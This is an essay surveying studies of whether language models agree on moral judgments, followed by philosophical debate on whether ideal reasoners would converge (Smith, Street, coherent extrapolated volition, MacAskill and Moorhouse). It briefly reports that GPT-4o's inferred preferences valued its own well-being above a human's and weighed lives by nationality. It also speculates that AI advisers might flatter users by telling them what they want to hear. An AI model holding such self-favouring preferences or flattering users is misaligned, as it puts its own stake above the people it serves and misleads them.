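Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and are then trained further to behave in certain ways. Several competing companies make them, and researchers can test them in ways they can't test philosophers. They can give every company's models the same thousands of cases, reword a case and ask again, or switch a model's extended reasoning on and off. If models from different companies kept reaching the same moral verdicts, this might support those verdicts, much as matching measurements from separate laboratories support a result in physics. The strength of that support would depend on how independent the models are of one another.

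### Familiar cases

Models agree about most ordinary moral cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 cases to five models from American and Chinese companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. All five gave the same verdict on 79 cases, including the switch case, where they said that diverting the trolley is permissible. Their agreement across all the cases was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

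The other 21 cases included versions of the footbridge dilemma, torture to find a ticking bomb, harmless violations of taboos, and autonomous weapons. Agreement on these was only 0.08, partly because Madur chose them because the models disagreed about them, but these cases also divide philosophers.

Models also usually agree with people. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short cases from an older test of moral judgment and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88–89% of the cases. The models agreed with one another on 91%, slightly more often than the human judges did (88%). The judges came from a pool of only five people with similar Central European backgrounds, so these figures are weak evidence about people in general.

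Models match people less well when people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behavior acceptable with the share of model answers that did. Even when they pooled several models, the two shares differed by 22 percentage points on average, and by about 30 when commenters were almost evenly split. In those cases the models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable". The test is slightly unfair, because someone who had thought a dilemma through would also give the same answer every time, and a model that doesn't reproduce a split among people may still be right.

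### Conflicts between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement among models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had models use a list of 3,307 values to write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then responded, and the researchers scored how strongly each response favored each of the two values.

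At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged widely on over 70,000. The differences often matched which company had made the model. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These counts don't measure how often models disagree about morality in general, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Many of the requests also concern what an assistant should write rather than which acts are wrong. Still, models that agree about familiar wrongs can evidently rank values differently when those values conflict.

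Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a simpler test and found differences between companies' models. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 brief descriptions of bad behavior from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. One describes a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and another describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

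The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did. On average, they rated cruelty and unfairness more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. For most companies, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the American average. Someone who thinks the average American cares too much about loyalty could see this as an improvement, but Kirgis could not tell which part of the training caused the difference.

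Newer models from different companies seem to share some priorities. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports 29,134 choices between acts, made by ten models from nine companies, and rates the acts using the Elo system from chess. Acts related to sanctity scored lowest in every model, and acts related to authority scored highest in eight. The averages were close, at 972 for sanctity and 1,019 for authority. If the ratings work as they do in chess, models would choose a typical authority act over a typical sanctity act only about 57% of the time.

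*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined whether models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. The researchers had models choose between two outcomes at a time and inferred each outcome's utility from the choices. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had more similar utilities. This is compatible with Kirgis's result, since models could become more alike while moving away from the average American.

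The paper suggests that more capable models share values because their training text overlaps, not because better reasoners discover the same values. Some of the preferences it found are also hard to regard as moral discoveries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

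### The reasons models give

People and models, like the members of a research ethics commission, can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues therefore asked both to explain their judgments, mostly by choosing from fixed lists. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three human judges called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. When judging excuses in general, people chose "irrelevant" more often than any other description (38% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

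For everyday wrongs, people and models could pick several principles from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both sides picked, divided by the number that either picked:

| Compared | Everyday wrongs | Excuses |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Leading models with each other | 0.69 | 0.48 |
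| People with models | 0.35 | 0.24 |

In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the leading models, made by three different companies, agreed with each other about reasons far more than people did. The researchers emphasize a smaller difference, between the reasons models give and the reasons people give. People's reasons overlapped with those of models only slightly less than with those of other people.

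Russo and colleagues found a similarly narrow range of values in the models' free-form reasons. The ten values models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

None of this shows that models have converged on a moral theory. In Madur's experiment, each model also labeled the ethical framework behind its verdict. Gemini 3 Flash chose "utilitarian" about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 chose "deontological" most often. A committed utilitarian would choose "utilitarian" every time, so these models resemble philosophers who draw on several theories without saying how those theories fit together. A model's stated reason may also have little to do with what produced its verdict.

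### Reasoning and debate

If better reasoning leads to agreement, models should agree more when they reason before answering. Madur ran each model with extended reasoning on and off. Overall agreement hardly changed, at 0.79 with reasoning and 0.78 without. On the 21 disputed cases, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but the study was too small to rule out chance. With reasoning on, a model also dissented in four of the 79 cases on which the models had agreed.

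We would expect some of this even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur sorted the cases by the answers the models gave without reasoning. If some of those answers were flukes, asking again would produce more agreement on the disputed cases and less on the others. Claude also reasoned only briefly, using an average of 33 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), or about a sentence or two, while the Chinese model Qwen used 2,639. Reasoning changed a model's stated framework more often than its verdict. For DeepSeek's model, the framework changed in 19% of cases and the verdict in 8%.

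In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose 1,000 Reddit dilemmas that commenters disagreed about and had three older models debate them. When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53–66% of the dilemmas, depending on the pair. If they disagreed, each read the other's argument and answered again, for up to four rounds. By the end, they disagreed on only 9–17%.

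The models did not change their verdicts equally, which casts doubt on whether they converged through argument. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT changed its first verdict in 0.6% of dilemmas and Gemini in 41%. Agreement also depended on speaking order. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered first and GPT could read its answer before replying, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when GPT answered first. If GPT had been responding only to the quality of Claude's arguments, it should have changed its verdict more often after reading them in the simultaneous debates. The models cited more of the same values in debates that ended in agreement, but they may have been copying each other's reasons along with the verdicts.

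### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

Language models can agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Their developers train them on much of the same text, including the same philosophy. Most philosophers would divert the trolley in the switch case, and Madur warns that models may have memorized textbook answers to trolley problems. Developers also train models on the output of other models, which can lead one company's model to repeat another's verdicts.

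Further training may also reduce the variety of opinion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes evidence that models were closer to the range of human values before developers trained them on human preferences than afterwards. Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. If two companies both tell their models to respect people's autonomy, we should expect both models to mention autonomy.

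A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of agreement. Suppose n models each make errors of the same typical size, and let r be the correlation between any two models' errors. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out when we average the models' answers. If r is 1, all the models make the same errors and averaging achieves nothing. In between, the variance of the average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single model. For m independent models it would be 1/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent models that the group is worth:

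m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve models whose errors correlate at r = 0.8 are equivalent to only m = 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.8) = 12 / 9.8, or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25.

A correlation of 0.8 is high but plausible. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses.

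| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |

This correlation could arise partly because some questions are hard for all models. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of smaller models to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed on their main test. Models also tend to make the same specific mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

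More capable models may be less independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and Hossain and colleagues found the same on their main test. So if more capable models also agree more about values, as *Utility Engineering* found, some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

These figures cannot be applied directly to ethics, because researchers calculate error correlations by comparing models' answers with correct ones, and disputed moral questions have no agreed answers. The correlation might be higher or lower in ethics than in forecasting. Agreement can still be some evidence that the models are right. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while a typical model was right on only about 68% of all questions. Some of the questions they agreed on were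 probably easier. But Kohli calculates that unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time if the models had been independent.

### Why disagreement is weak evidence too

Disagreement between models, like agreement, may be weak evidence about whether reasoning can settle moral questions. Although the models are capable reasoners with much in common, their verdicts may differ because of choices their developers made. If one company trains its model to refuse risky requests and another trains its model to be as useful as possible, the models will respond differently to a question about dangerous chemicals. Two employees with different company handbooks could differ in the same way, even if neither had thought about the ethics.

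Zhang and colleagues compared the responses of five OpenAI models with the rules OpenAI publishes for them. All five models broke the rules on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The researchers concluded that many of the requests that produced the most disagreement exposed conflicts within the rules. For example, one rule tells models to assume that users have good intentions, while others tell them to withhold information that could be dangerous. When someone asks for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, a model may break one rule or the other whatever it does. Some of the disagreement between models therefore reflects incomplete instructions, which better drafting could fix.

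Models' verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the moral question. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verdicts vary with the language of the question, its framing, and the character a user asks the model to play. Rewording alone may matter less now, since each model in Madur's test gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded cases. But when neither of two models has a stable answer to a question, they could still disagree only because a researcher asked each of them once.

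### An experiment that would tell us more

A more informative experiment would use models that really are separate, and would give them time to reflect. It could go like this:

1. Train several models from scratch on the same mathematics and science, but give each one the moral and religious writing of a different tradition, such as Confucian, Islamic or modern European thought. Keep other models' outputs out of the training text.
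2. Train them further only on questions with known answers, without rules about values.
3. Ask them about new moral cases, including conflicts between values and choices about very large populations.
4. Give them all the same relevant facts and let each reflect alone at length, then ask again.
5. Let them read one another's arguments in random order, without learning which verdicts the others accept. Include some deliberately bad arguments, to check that good ones change more verdicts.

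Researchers could also use the questions with known answers to measure how much the models' errors still correlate. For comparison, they could repeat the same steps with a second group of models, all trained on the same mixture of traditions.

If the separated models began with different verdicts and came to agree while reflecting alone, neither shared moral texts nor conformity could easily explain the agreement. It would be better evidence for convergence than anything in the existing studies, especially if the models also came to accept the same principles and explanations. It still would not prove that they had found moral truths, because every human tradition comes from the same species, with similar needs and perhaps similar biases. If the models instead agreed about the facts and the logic but kept their different verdicts, that would support Horn's worry that people can reason equally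 well from different intuitions and never agree.

The main difficulty is finding enough text. Traditions have borrowed from one another for centuries, and a model trained only on writing from before that contact might be too weak to reason well. A simpler experiment would start with two copies of an existing model, train one to accept Kant's theory and the other to accept utilitarianism, and then let both reflect. But if the copies ended up agreeing, it would be hard to tell whether they had reasoned their way to the same view or returned to the original model's values.

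## Whether ideal or superhuman moral reasoners would end up in the same place

Nobody has yet tested whether separately trained models, or separate groups of people, would agree about ethics if they had unlimited time to reflect. Some philosophers have instead tried to work out what perfect reasoners would conclude, and others have tried to forecast what people might conclude with help from machines far more intelligent than themselves. Much of the dispute is about how far different starting values would prevent such reasoners from agreeing.

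### Smith's convergence requirement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would want the same things. On his account, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it in your situation. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out Smith's conditions for being fully rational, none of which specifies what a person must want. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, deliberate correctly, and imagine their options properly. They also do not suffer from depression or apathy, and they try to make their desires coherent.

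Smith thought there could be no reasons for acting unless fully rational people agreed in their desires. Otherwise, your reasons would depend on the desires you happened to start with, and he thought that arbitrary desires could not justify anything. The agreement must include every possible rational being, not just actual people. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone alive wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but other possible people might have wanted something else.

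Smith allowed for differences in taste. If you prefer wine and I prefer beer, we can still agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. But people don't treat all their desires as tastes. Sobel borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also wants not to be cruel, even if he were to come to want to be. For Smith's convergence to occur, rational beings would have to agree about which desires are mere tastes and about all the rest. The rest include personal ideals, such as always dressing well, that people don't expect others to share.

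Even this much agreement might not end conflict. By Smith's standard, two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have the same desire, because each wants the same thing from their own point of view. If every rational being wanted only its own pleasure, their desires would all converge, but they would still fight. Parents who each put their own children first could likewise share a desire and still conflict. Howard's *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) argues that we have to rethink convergence to make room for reasons like the ones these parents have.

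Sobel rejects the requirement itself. If you deliberated perfectly and then learned that other perfect reasoners had ended up with different desires, Smith's view would imply that you have no reasons at all, not even to avoid pain or to choose the ice cream you like. Sobel finds this absurd, and it does seem that someone could have a reason to avoid pain whatever anyone else wants.

Smith argued that rational people would converge because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked permanent. Sobel replies that many of those arguments contained factual or logical errors, relied on religious authority, or succeeded because the people who might have objected had no power. They also mostly took place among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. To support Smith, we would need cases in which good arguments led people from radically different cultures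 to agree, and even those cases would involve only human beings.

### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that people's reasons for action depend on what follows from their own values, and that consistency places few limits on what those values can be. She uses Gibbard's example of an imaginary Caligula who values torturing people for fun and whose values are perfectly coherent. He already knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and enjoys torturing them for that reason, so more information would not change his mind. Street accepts that he would have conclusive reasons to torture people.

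Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard answer that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality. Roughly, they argue that Caligula must value his own capacity to choose his ends, and so, to be consistent, he must value it in others too. Caligula can reply that he values his capacity because it is his. It is hard to find a contradiction in that reply, just as it was hard for Hare to show that I must give Napoleon's wishes the same weight as my own.

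Moral realists can say that Caligula is coherent and wrong. They could also say that an ideal reasoner has to recognize that agony is bad, so Caligula isn't one. This would restore convergence, but only by putting a moral conclusion into the definition of "ideal".

Two perfect reasoners with different values would also have no reason to defer to each other. A peer's disagreement can be a sign that you have made a mistake, but the blog post *ideal disagreement* (2010) points out that perfect reasoners can be sure they have made none. If one thinks that the badness of pain rises and falls with the moon, the other can only conclude that they started from different assumptions. Conciliationism might therefore reduce disagreement among imperfect people but not among ideal reasoners.

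Some philosophers still expect ideal reasoners to converge. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (Robson 2022) discusses a magistrate who can satisfy an angry mob by punishing an innocent man, a case that anti-realists have used as evidence of deep disagreement. Robson argues that people's conflicting answers reveal defects, such as partiality, that ideal reasoners would not have. Such defects could explain much actual disagreement, but partiality is a defect only if reason requires impartiality, and Caligula would deny that it does.

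Smith now thinks his own argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who study each other's premises and do their best to reach reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them reasoned badly, we would have to know which premises deserved belief. Smith could not answer that the premises that deserve belief are the ones that lead to moral truth, because he was using convergence to show that moral truth exists.

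In 1994 Smith tried to exclude some reasoners by accusing them of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. One was Gilbert Harman's "successful criminal", who sees no reason not to harm people outside his own circle. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's response is inadequate. A criminal could presumably listen to everyone's arguments, admit that he might be mistaken, and still not care about his victims. Smith now concedes that he never managed to define arrogance without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

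Smith has a new argument for convergence, based on what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is good at living off its host. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, so Smith thinks we can also rank them from better to worse. He argues that we can derive from this moral requirements that apply to every reflective agent, and that these requirements are deontological (though consequentialists could represent them with a suitable ranking of outcomes).

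If this argument works, Shinger and Caligula have both made a mistake. But Caligula seems to be very good at getting what he wants, so the argument needs a richer standard for being a good agent, one that he fails to meet. He could then ask why he should care about meeting that standard. Enoch has made this objection to other attempts to derive morality from agency.

### Conflicting advice from one person's ideal selves

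Even a single person may have more than one ideal self. Imagine that Nadia is deciding whether to leave a strict religious community. She would end up devout if she read its best scholars before its critics, and secular if she read the critics first. Each of these future Nadias knows the same facts and has made no logical error by her own standards, yet one would advise her to stay and the other to leave.

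Eric Sampson has raised this problem of conflicting ideal advice as an objection to theories on which your reasons depend on what your idealized self would want. The order of two trolley cases affected how philosophers answered them in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and it is not obvious which order misled them. This casts some doubt on the idea that a truly ideal reasoner would be unaffected by the order in which she met the arguments. Nadia could also follow only the advice that all her ideal selves share. They would probably agree that she should not lie to her family, but their shared advice would not help her with the decision she was worried about.

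The result therefore depends on the idealizing procedure, a subject of Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse list some of the choices a person would have to make: how to resolve conflicts among their values, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far to move from their current beliefs. Two people who started with the same values could end up with different ones if they made these choices differently.

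Reflection can also change the concepts people use to state their values. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extremes of what might happen when people restate their values in terms of a better understanding of the world. Similar values might end up far apart because of small details in how people restate them, a possibility the post associates with moral anti-realism. Or very different values might turn out to be about the same underlying thing, which it associates with moral realism. The post treats everything in between as a matter of degree.

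### Coherent extrapolated volition

These questions become practical if someone builds a very powerful machine and has to decide what it should do. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to people's moral views, taking into account their wish to become better people and how they would influence one another as they matured.

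He uses three terms to describe how such an extrapolation can go wrong:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Fred might develop in several different ways.
- **Muddle** is inconsistency, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

The machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. This isn't simple majority rule, since a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. (Two days after writing these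 rules, he decided that they might not belong in the machine's starting instructions.)

The proposal depends on some convergence, but not on everyone converging on one moral theory. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version, in which the machine would act only on what most people agreed about. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about much else. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

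*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. The hunter-gatherer might share the scientist's interests if he had the same education. But then his extrapolated wishes may mostly reflect that education, and a different education might have produced different wishes.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, considered giving machines an explicit moral theory instead. They warned that consequentialism has many "free variables", details that the basic theory leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict. They also compared machines designed to follow a theory with humans who endorse the same principles. LessWrong's *Moral divergence* summarizes their argument and includes their point that theories that recommend similar acts today need not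 produce similar behavior in machines. A human utilitarian who overlooks something in the theory still has ordinary sympathies and habits, whereas a machine might follow the theory as written. Human consequentialists may therefore agree partly because of what they have in common as humans.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's case against expecting convergence

MacAskill reports in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that surprisingly many people expect convergence. They think that even if one person ruled the world, the future would have a good chance of being nearly ideal, since the ruler would eventually work out what was best and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold accurate views about what makes the future good and be motivated to act on them.

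Their first argument is that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten meters will still be close together, whichever way they went. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a meter apart after ten meters but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Present agreement might similarly be due to how little anyone has reflected so far.

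Comparing reflection to a random walk assumes that nothing draws people's views together. In a simple model, two people's views are points on a line, and each step of reflection moves each view one unit up or down at random. If the two start together, their views will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 steps. If each step also moves both views a tenth of the way toward the same point, the typical gap settles at about three units, however far apart they started. The random walk therefore shows what would happen if reflection were mostly random, but philosophers dispute whether moral truth or shared human nature exerts such a pull.

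Advanced technology could make people diverge faster. Some might stay human while others enhanced themselves or copied their minds into computers and altered the copies. People could also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such systems would probably reason about ethics better than any human, as Bostrom hoped, and would settle many factual and logical disputes. But they think people who start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting could still reach different moral conclusions.

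Training the advisers is also difficult. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that skills are much easier to train when developers have plenty of uncontroversial right answers, which they lack for moral reasoning. An AI system might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear. If every group's adviser did this, better technology would make each group more confident without bringing the groups closer together.

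People might also refuse to act on what they would conclude. If you suspected that after many years of reflection you would no longer think your partner deserved special treatment, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Many people would see this changed self as a stranger whose advice they had no reason to take. Politicians, similarly, tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook. Explaining the changed self's arguments might not help, just as it would not help to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

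Wealth may not make people more altruistic, even once they have satisfied all their selfish wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion could earn at a 5% return. Very rich people in the future might want to collect galaxies. Altruists could still gain influence over time because they have more reason to save for the distant future, but patient people with selfish or mistaken goals also have more reason to save.

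#### If moral realism is true

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, since people would have something to discover. But they expect the correct view to seem strange, and perhaps alien, to most people. Some philosophers think believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation not to do it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices, as many of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. If instead you can believe an act is wrong and not care, as other philosophers think, everyone could accept the correct theory and ignore it.

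These are reasons to doubt that people would *act* alike, but they do little to show that ideal reasoners would disagree about what is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely. Whether moral beliefs would motivate a machine is a separate question.

#### If moral anti-realism is true

In discussing anti-realism, MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, the view that what is right or good depends on people's own attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People have different preferences, so they could not all converge on yours. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what you would prefer after ideal reflection. But if there is no objectively correct morality, it would be odd for there to be an objectively correct way to reflect. Each person would use the procedure they preferred, and they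 might reach different conclusions as a result.

Ethics also has many "free parameters", details that a general theory doesn't settle. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree about which physical structures can feel pleasure, which produce it most efficiently, and which possible experiences are best. Non-utilitarians have even more to decide, such as how to weigh knowledge against happiness. If a theory left 20 such details open and two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all of them only about 12% of the time.

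This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but whether exact agreement matters depends on how good a slightly different future would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are right, two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of pleasure might each see the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. If a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best, small disagreements would lose little value. Neither possibility gives us much reason to expect ideal human reasoners to disagree about slavery.

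### Trade instead of agreement

People with different values could still get much of what they want by trading. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better as a result, though neither has changed their mind. On a larger scale, people with fairly ordinary values might keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies we can reach, which would give each group a future close to its ideal.

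The same resources can sometimes serve two ideals. For example, a hedonist and someone who values wisdom could create a society whose members were both blissful and wise. Surprisingly, trade may be harder between people with more similar values. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future, provided that at least some people come to hold the right values. They identify several obstacles:

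- **Unlimited wants:** if each group always values more resources as much as it valued the first ones, and wants to use them in its own way, there is little to gain from trading.
- **Concentrated power:** a small ruling group may not include anyone with the right values.
- **Bans:** a majority might forbid something that a minority thinks especially valuable.
- **Threats:** someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources.

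If bad things count for more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. A reader replying to the newsletter summary asks whether such threats assume that people are overconfident about their moral views, which greater intelligence might correct. Such correction may help when the person making the threat wants to do what is right, but a selfish person could make the same threat without holding any moral view.

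These arguments made MacAskill somewhat more optimistic. In an earlier book, he estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. He now estimates 5–10%. He and Moorhouse compare the search for an ideal future to sailing toward a small, distant island. In the discussion thread, another reader objects that, by their own account, the ship will probably miss the island. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps getting better wherever it ends up. People with different moral theories could probably agree on many such improvements without first agreeing on the destination.

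Trade lets people live with a moral disagreement without settling who is right. A Kantian and a utilitarian might divide the galaxies between them, but the terms would depend on who had power when the bargaining started and what would happen if it failed.

### An illustrative update

How much should the evidence from actual philosophers change our expectations about ideal ones? We can make the reasoning explicit with some invented numbers. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that ideal human reasoners would converge on a moral theory. You then consider two facts:

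1. Moral philosophers have disagreed about theory for a very long time. Suppose the chance of this is 0.5 if ideal reasoners would converge and 0.9 if they would not.
2. Philosophers largely agree on many applied questions. Suppose the chance of this is 0.8 if ideal reasoners would converge and 0.6 if they would not.

After the first fact, the probability of convergence is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

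and after the second it is

(0.36 × 0.8) / (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

So you end up at about 43%, slightly less optimistic than when you began. But the result depends on the numbers we put in, and people who explain the disagreement differently will choose different ones:

| Assumption | Chance of lasting disagreement (if ideal reasoners converge / if not) | Chance of applied agreement (if ideal reasoners converge / if not) | Final probability of convergence |
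|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 43% |
| Secular ethics is too young, or too hard for humans, for us to expect agreement yet | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 54% |
| Philosophers already reason almost ideally | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 23% |
| Shared politics would produce applied agreement anyway | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 36% |

Someone who accepts Parfit's explanation of the disagreement can therefore become more confident of convergence after looking at the evidence, while someone who accepts Leiter's becomes much less confident. A person's initial confidence matters even more. With the original numbers, someone who started at 20% would end at 16%, and someone who started at 80% would end at 75%.

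The calculation also assumes that the two facts are independent once we know whether ideal reasoners would converge. This is doubtful, because academic training could affect how philosophers think about both theory and practice. The figures are for convergence in theory, and lasting disagreement between Kantians and utilitarians is weaker evidence against convergence in verdicts.

### Minds with unrelated starting points

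All the evidence in this calculation comes from human beings, who share much of their psychology. Aliens, or AI systems with very different goals, might not share it. Street thinks that if we fully imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula, he will seem more like an alien than like any cruel person we know. Such a Caligula is therefore weak evidence that human beings would disagree after ideal reflection, but better evidence that some possible minds would.

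MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities: hardly any beings with different preferences would converge; humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems; or many humans, aliens and AI systems would all converge. They find the second less plausible than people usually suppose. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same precise view of the best future. If people did converge on one, the cause would probably be a feature of the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct theory, and this could lead other minds to converge too.

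The second possibility looks more plausible for less precise agreement. Human beings might all condemn torture for fun because they can all feel pain and sympathy, even if they never agree about the best use of a galaxy. Other species might also share some human rules. Two alien species, one devoted to building towers and the other to digging tunnels, would both get more done if their members kept promises and did not steal. They would then share those rules with us and with each other while disagreeing completely about their purpose.

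Convergence among all minds includes convergence among humans, so it cannot be more likely. If we keep the 43% figure for humans and think there is a 30% chance that whatever united them would also unite unrelated minds, the chance of universal convergence is about 13%. If we follow MacAskill and Moorhouse and expect the two kinds of convergence to go together, we might raise the 30% to 80%, which gives 34%. There is very little evidence for choosing between these numbers, since every moral philosopher so far has been human and language models learn mostly from human writing.

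MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should mostly act as if broad convergence is possible, because our efforts to improve the future would accomplish more if it is. If hardly anyone will ever share your values, the obvious way to promote them is to seek power, but even with a hundred times more power you would control very little of the world. This argument gives us a reason to act as if convergence is possible, but it does not make convergence more likely.
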